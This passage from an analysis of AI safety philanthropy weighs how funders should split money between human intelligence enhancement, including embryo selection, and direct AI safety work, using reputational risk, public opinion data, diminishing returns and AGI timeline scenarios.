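|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 1.003 times as good | 1.05 times as good |
| $1 billion | 1.1 times as good | 2.5 times as good |
| $1.8 billion | 1.2 times as good | 3.7 times as good |

The first row is roughly the size of Tallinn's AI grants in 2025, and the second is close to what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The same grant can be worthwhile for Tallinn and a mistake for Coefficient Giving, even if they agree about the science. This may partly explain why Tallinn is the exception.

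But scandals also hurt people who had nothing to do with the grant, so a small donor who considers only their own reputation will take too many risks with other people's reputations. The last row counts all the money donors gave to direct AI safety work in 2026. Tallinn should use that row instead of the first if a scandal over one of his grants would harm the whole field.

The reputational loss doesn't shrink much with the size of the grant, because a journalist can write the same article about $200,000 as about $2 million. A 10 per cent chance of losing 3 per cent of $1 billion is an expected loss of $3 million. To make up for that, a $200,000 grant would have to be 16 times as good as the funder's usual grants, while a $20 million grant would have to be only 1.15 times as good. A large foundation that is worried about its reputation should therefore avoid token grants and enter the field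 only if it decides that enhancement deserves substantial funding.

On the same assumptions, the $10 million germline grant from the earlier cost example would need to be 1.3 times as good to offset the expected damage to reputation. At a hazard rate of 5 per cent, the cost of reducing risk by 0.01 points would rise from $19 million to about $25 million. Doubling the hazard rate would raise that cost far more. Damage to reputation is therefore decisive only if a scandal is much more likely or much more harmful than the table assumes.

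Nobody has good figures for either. One commenter on Berger's post observed that nearly all the bad press about effective altruism in the previous year was about FTX, AI risk and billionaires' influence, not the areas Good Ventures was abandoning. This suggests that unusual causes attract less hostile attention than funders fear, although the press might treat genetic selection for intelligence very differently from a few small grants to study shrimp.

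Habryka thinks the movement would lose donors like Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin if it avoided strange ideas, because its willingness to follow unusual arguments attracted them in the first place. Moskovitz found this implausible. He had watched the movement become less appealing to other funders as it expanded, and believed the two were related. Both may be right about different donors, in which case an enhancement grant would attract some and drive others away.

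### Is the taboo weaker than funders think?

Benson-Tilsen tells effective altruists that the subject is "probably not nearly as taboo" as they believe. He points out that mainstream journals publish papers on it and government committees discuss how to regulate it. As a rough guess, he puts public opinion at 45 to 55 on using the technology to prevent disease and 30 to 70 on using it to increase intelligence. He suspects that many people who oppose raising intelligence have no firm objection to it but don't know how to allow it without also allowing worse uses.

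People already accept some kinds of embryo selection. Mother Jones reports that in 44 per cent of IVF cycles, patients test their embryos for extra chromosomes or easily detected disorders. But they do this mostly to avoid serious illness, so it is weak evidence of how they would feel about selecting embryos for intelligence.

At the Berkeley Genomics Project's 2025 summit, Max Berry cited a Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries, published in 2020. A majority in every country approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth.

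But Undark reported that in 16 of the 20 countries in the same survey, most people called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology, and in three of the others that was the most common answer. Many of the same people therefore approved of the treatment but disapproved of the research needed to develop it. Sam Riedijk, a psychologist who runs public discussions about embryo editing in the Netherlands, warns that the wording of a question can change the answer. Her group reviewed ten years of public opinion studies and found that the participants were mostly white and highly educated.

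The Pew question about disease also doesn't show what people think of strong enhancement, which is what an AI safety funder would be paying for. If Benson-Tilsen's own guess is about right, most people oppose it, though he may still be right that their opposition is shallow. Another reader of *New cause area* was less optimistic, noting that many countries still restrict genetically modified food although the evidence mostly shows that it is safe. People are likely to feel more strongly about enhancing babies than about modifying food.

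General public opinion may be the wrong thing to measure. A foundation can tolerate mild disapproval from 70 per cent of the public, most of whom will never hear of it. It has more to lose if a tenth of the researchers it wants to hire refuse to work there, or if one senator who was ready to sponsor an AI bill changes their mind. Funders could ask their own staff, grantees and political contacts how they would react. The answers would give much better estimates of p and L than a poll of 20 countries.

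Fear of being called eugenicists explains only part of why funders have stayed out. They probably also doubt that enhancement would work, or that it would work soon enough. The fear applies mainly to embryos, because an adult who volunteers for a brain implant is making a choice about their own body, and nobody is deciding which child should be born. Research on adult enhancement would therefore put funders' reputations at much less risk, yet there is little sign that the large AI safety funders are paying for it either.

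## How should a funder split a budget when the estimates disagree this much?

A funder splitting a budget between enhancement and direct safety work does the most good by putting each dollar where it would help more, until the next dollar would do equal good in either. If even the first dollar for enhancement would do less good than the last dollar for direct work, enhancement should get nothing.

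### Why a small weight can earn a small share

Suppose (the figures are invented) that each doubling of spending on direct work lowers existential risk by 0.19 percentage points, and each doubling of spending on enhancement lowers it by 0.01 points. The value of the next dollar is proportional to those figures divided by the amount already spent, so it is equal in both when direct work gets 19 times as much money. If a doubling is worth a for direct work and b for enhancement, enhancement's share is

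b ÷ (a + b)

which here is 5 per cent, or $90 million of a $1.8 billion budget. Someone half as hopeful about enhancement should cut the share to about 2.6 per cent, not to zero. Philanthropists have set aside at most about $4 million for 2026, which would be the right amount if a doubling of enhancement did about 1/450 as much good as a doubling of direct work.

Money that companies and governments already spend on the same steps also counts toward the total. If they spend $50 million a year, donors should add only $42.5 million, and if they spend $100 million, donors should add nothing.

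The example assumes that every doubling does equal good. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, predicts this pattern for fields such as research and lobbying, which are made up of many unrelated, one-off problems. Alignment and governance fit that description fairly well. Strong enhancement is more like a single engineering project, in which solving half the problems may produce nothing usable.

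### If enhancement needs a minimum sum

Suppose enhancement achieves nothing until it receives $200 million a year. The best budget for enhancement is then either zero or at least $200 million. The $90 million would be wasted, and taking it from direct work would raise existential risk by 0.014 points. Taking $200 million would raise it by 0.032 points, which is worthwhile only if the enhancement programme lowers risk by more than that.

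If nobody knows the minimum a programme needs, a partial contribution can make sense again. When the minimum is equally likely to be any sum up to $400 million, each extra million has a one in 400 chance of being the one that makes the programme work. Some projects have no large minimum, since a good intelligence test or a shared cell line is useful by itself. For a big foundation, however, a small controversial grant may harm its other work as much as a large one would, so very small shares are a bad idea.

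A funder can also reach a minimum by saving. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money for AI risk and chooses how much to spend each year. In the model, the chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A rich funder does best by spending right away to reach the steep part, while a poorer one does better by saving until it can get there.

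### When every donor backs the favourite

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen argues that donors can be right about what matters most and still divide their money badly, because each funds their top few projects without checking what the others have neglected. If they all expect AGI within ten years, a project that would help in 30 years gets nothing. People then stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect funding, and funders don't see any good ones to support.

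If 100 donors with $18 million each correctly believe that enhancement deserves 5 per cent of the total, but each gives only to the cause it favours most, enhancement receives nothing instead of $90 million. They could fix this if each donor gave enhancement 5 per cent of its money, or if five donors gave it everything.

The usual answer is that a small donor shouldn't split a gift at all. *Giving your all* (Landsburg, 1997) argues that people who care about those they are helping will support only the cause they find most worthy, and that donors often spread their money around because they want to feel good. A gift that is tiny compared with the cause hardly changes what the next dollar can do there, so the best cause for the donor's first dollar is also the best for the rest of the gift.

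This reply is compatible with Benson-Tilsen's argument, as long as the donor ranks causes by how much good an extra dollar would do, given what everyone else has donated. A small donor should then give everything to enhancement if others have underfunded it, and nothing if they have overfunded it. The 5 per cent share is a target for the whole field, so an individual donor has no reason to split their own giving that way.

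*Philanthropic diversification* makes an exception for very large gifts and very small charities, and enhancement groups are small enough for this to matter. A gift of $100,000 would nearly double what the Berkeley Genomics Project raised on Manifund in ten months, so even a fairly small donor might run out of good uses for the money there. Several donors could also fill the same gap if they don't talk to one another first.

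Toby Ord gives Benson-Tilsen some support in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He suspects that people working on AI risk are betting on early AGI rather than just hedging against it, though he admits that the whole portfolio is hard to see. He thinks they probably undervalue work that takes five years or more to produce results. He gives AI powerful enough to transform the world a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps 80 per cent of its value.

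But Ord's examples are books, doctorates and new research fields, which mostly produce results within ten years. His median date for the arrival of such AI is 2038, and he leaves a 10 per cent chance that it is more than 100 years away. A curve fitted to his figures gives roughly a one in four chance that it will not have arrived in 40 years. An enhancement project that took 40 years to produce results would therefore keep about a quarter of its value, so it would have to be much better than the alternatives in other respects.

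### Does uncertainty justify spreading the money?

One commenter on *New cause area* called enhancement a "secondary strategy" that might deserve some money as a hedge. Investors hedge because losing everything would ruin them. A donor who wants to do the most good on average has no such reason, and should diversify only once the next dollar would do more good elsewhere than in the favourite option.

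Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) sets out the approach of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which puts substantial money behind each worldview it finds highly plausible. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as the belief that animals matter nearly as much as people. Karnofsky guessed that in areas such as AI risk, giving ten times as much would do only about twice as much good.

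If that guess is right, splitting the budget can do more good than backing the best option. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget would do five units of good if spent on the best one and one unit if spent on any of the others. Putting the whole budget into the best one would only double its good to ten units, while dividing the money equally would achieve 14. Cook and Corlouer assumed almost the same rate of diminishing returns for research, though Cook admits spending as little as five minutes on some of the model's inputs.

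Karnofsky adds that working in several areas lets a foundation expand quickly if it changes its mind, and that one full-time employee with a few part-time advisers is enough to cover a new cause. He doesn't recommend the approach to someone giving $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

The current version, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, relies more on moral philosophy. Its main argument is that some values have no common scale, so nobody can calculate how much animal suffering is worth a given reduction in existential risk. That argument doesn't help enhancement much, because advocates of enhancement and alignment researchers want to prevent the same catastrophe and disagree mostly about facts, such as when AGI will arrive. Only diminishing returns and the value of keeping options open could justify a share for enhancement,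 and both matter less if enhancement looks hundreds of times worse than direct safety work.

Funders may use a much cruder method. Tallinn's three theme rounds have $2–4 million each, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund set the same range for two other tracks, one on AI and freedom and one on AI and fairness. The next dollar is unlikely to do equal good in all five with those budgets. Equal sums are still a reasonable way to start when nobody has good estimates, provided the funder adjusts them after seeing the applications.

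### Hedging across AGI dates

A funder can spread money across possible dates for AGI instead of across worldviews. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work early and to work on risks that might come early, because more people will join later. This is a reason to start slow biological research on enhancement now. But it also weakens the case for enhancement, because it favours preparing for AGI in 2030 over preparing for AGI in 2060, when many others will have had time to help.

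A funder should consider both how likely AGI is to arrive at each date and what its money could achieve if AGI came then. Forethought's note on short timelines estimates only the second, which it calls leverage. For money aimed at preventing an AI takeover, it puts leverage highest if AGI is closer to ten years away than two, since new organisations need time to grow. Even ten years is much too soon for germline enhancement to help.

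Cook and Corlouer found few cases in which funders who expect AGI soon should save their money for a world where it comes late. One such case requires that success is very unlikely now but would become much more likely after a few decades of preparation, that other catastrophes are unlikely to happen first, and that influence over AI developers either stays affordable or isn't very important. The first condition is close to Benson-Tilsen's view of alignment. The last is harder to accept, because anyone who wants a pause needs a lot of influence.

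The model has serious limits. It leaves out any effect of spending on when AGI arrives, and it handles research by outsiders badly, which matters most if AGI is decades away. A reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* asked whether its results were absurd, since the heaviest spending could begin after the most likely year for AGI. More than half of the wealth Cook and Corlouer counted in October 2022 belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the following month.

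### Paying first for research that could change the decision

Some uncertainty is cheap to reduce. Suppose a funder with $10 million thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that enhancement is three times as good as direct work and an 80 per cent chance that it is 0.3 times as good. Enhancement is then 0.84 times as good on average, so direct work is the better choice. If a study revealed the truth, there is a 20 per cent chance that the funder would switch to enhancement, and the average gain would be worth another $4 million of direct work. Even a study with a one in ten chance of settling the question would be worth $400,000, far more than it costs to consult a dozen stem-cell biologists.

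Better forecasts of AGI can be even more valuable because they affect the whole budget. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) considered a funder who is almost certain that AGI is a medium distance away, then becomes almost certain that it is close. Changing the spending plan to match improves the result by 40 per cent, or by 20 per cent if the funder's view shifts in the other direction. But no forecaster can provide that much certainty, and research that couldn't change the decision has no value to a funder. For example, someone who will reject germline work because AGI is too close doesn't need a better estimate of how many IQ points it could add.

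### Releasing money in stages

A funder can also hold back some money until events show how much time is left. Cook and Corlouer added a "fire alarm" to the model, a warning that tells funders exactly when AGI will arrive. Spending a tenth of funders' money in the last six months raised the model's measure of success by 36 per cent, and spending a fifth in the last year raised it by 56 per cent. A funder waiting to support enhancement would need the opposite signal, such as a long pause in AI development, which would show that there is time for enhancement to be used.

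In the earlier cost example, a funder could reduce existential risk more by waiting to see whether governments agree to a 30-year pause. With a hazard rate of 10 per cent and a one in ten chance of the pause, spending $10 million on germline research now lowers the risk by about 0.0031 points. Spending it on direct work lowers the risk by 0.0020 points, if direct work costs $50 million per 0.01 points. If the funder waits, then pays for enhancement if governments agree and direct work if they don't, the average reduction is about 0.0041 points.

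That assumes the delay does no harm. If direct work bought after the wait does less than about half as much good, the funder would do better to pay for enhancement now. Waiting also does more harm when an experiment takes ten years and can't be sped up. A sensible plan would therefore pay for a few slow experiments immediately and hold back most of the money until there is a pause or a method is proven, for example by independent laboratories producing healthy animals from cells with corrected chemical marks. The funder should write down the event, a deadline and where the money goes if the event doesn't happen. Otherwise scientists can't plan around the promise, and the funder can keep changing the conditions.

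### Three funders

For each of three forecasts, the table compares having germline enhancement in 10 years with having it in 20, using Benson-Tilsen's detailed model. The suggested sums are judgements for a funder with $50 million a year.

| Funder's forecast | Risk averted | Enhancement budget |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of AGI by 2033 | 0.5 points | Nothing, apart from perhaps $100,000 for expert advice |
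| Even chance of AGI by 2055 | 6.5 points | About $5 million a year, rising if good projects remain |
| Even chance by 2033 without a pause, but a 60% chance that a 30-year pause starts soon | 6.4 points | About $2 million a year, plus a $10 million reserve |

These reductions assume that enhanced people always succeed and that AGI is otherwise always fatal, so each funder should scale them down.

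A funder who expects AGI by 2033 should spend quickly on direct work, starting with good advocacy and governance groups that the large foundations have overlooked. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the best spending rate is about 35 per cent of capital a year this decade if alignment is hard and the median forecast for AGI is 2030. If AI progress has clearly stalled by the early 2030s, this funder should reconsider.

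The rule favours enhancement for a funder who expects AGI after 2050. At a hazard rate of about 2.4 per cent, the germline grant in the cost example lowers risk by 0.01 points for about $12 million, which is less than even the most optimistic cost estimate for direct work. The funder should start with only $5 million because few people are ready to use the money well, and that amount would already more than double Tallinn's round. The rest should go to direct work that will still be useful in 30 years, such as training researchers and building institutions that could enforce a ban.

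This funder could instead save the whole budget. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a model in which donors should invest all their capital for now if AGI is very unlikely this decade. Waiting makes more sense for alignment research, which may become easier to direct once people know what AGI will look like, than for a ten-year animal study, where a later start delays the results.

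A funder who thinks a pause is likely must also estimate how long it would last. If the 60 per cent chance is of a ten-year pause, the benefit in the table falls from 6.4 points to 1.1, and enhancement deserves little more money than it would if the funder expected no pause. The brief pause that Bostrom favours would be useless for enhancement, and he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

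If a long pause still depends on more campaigning, the funder should pay for the campaign first. If governments are likely to agree to a pause whatever this funder does, another campaign grant changes little, and preparing to use the time becomes more valuable. The $2 million a year would pay for slow experiments now. The $10 million should go to enhancement only after governments adopt a binding halt that looks likely to last for decades. If they haven't done so by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, the money should go to direct work.
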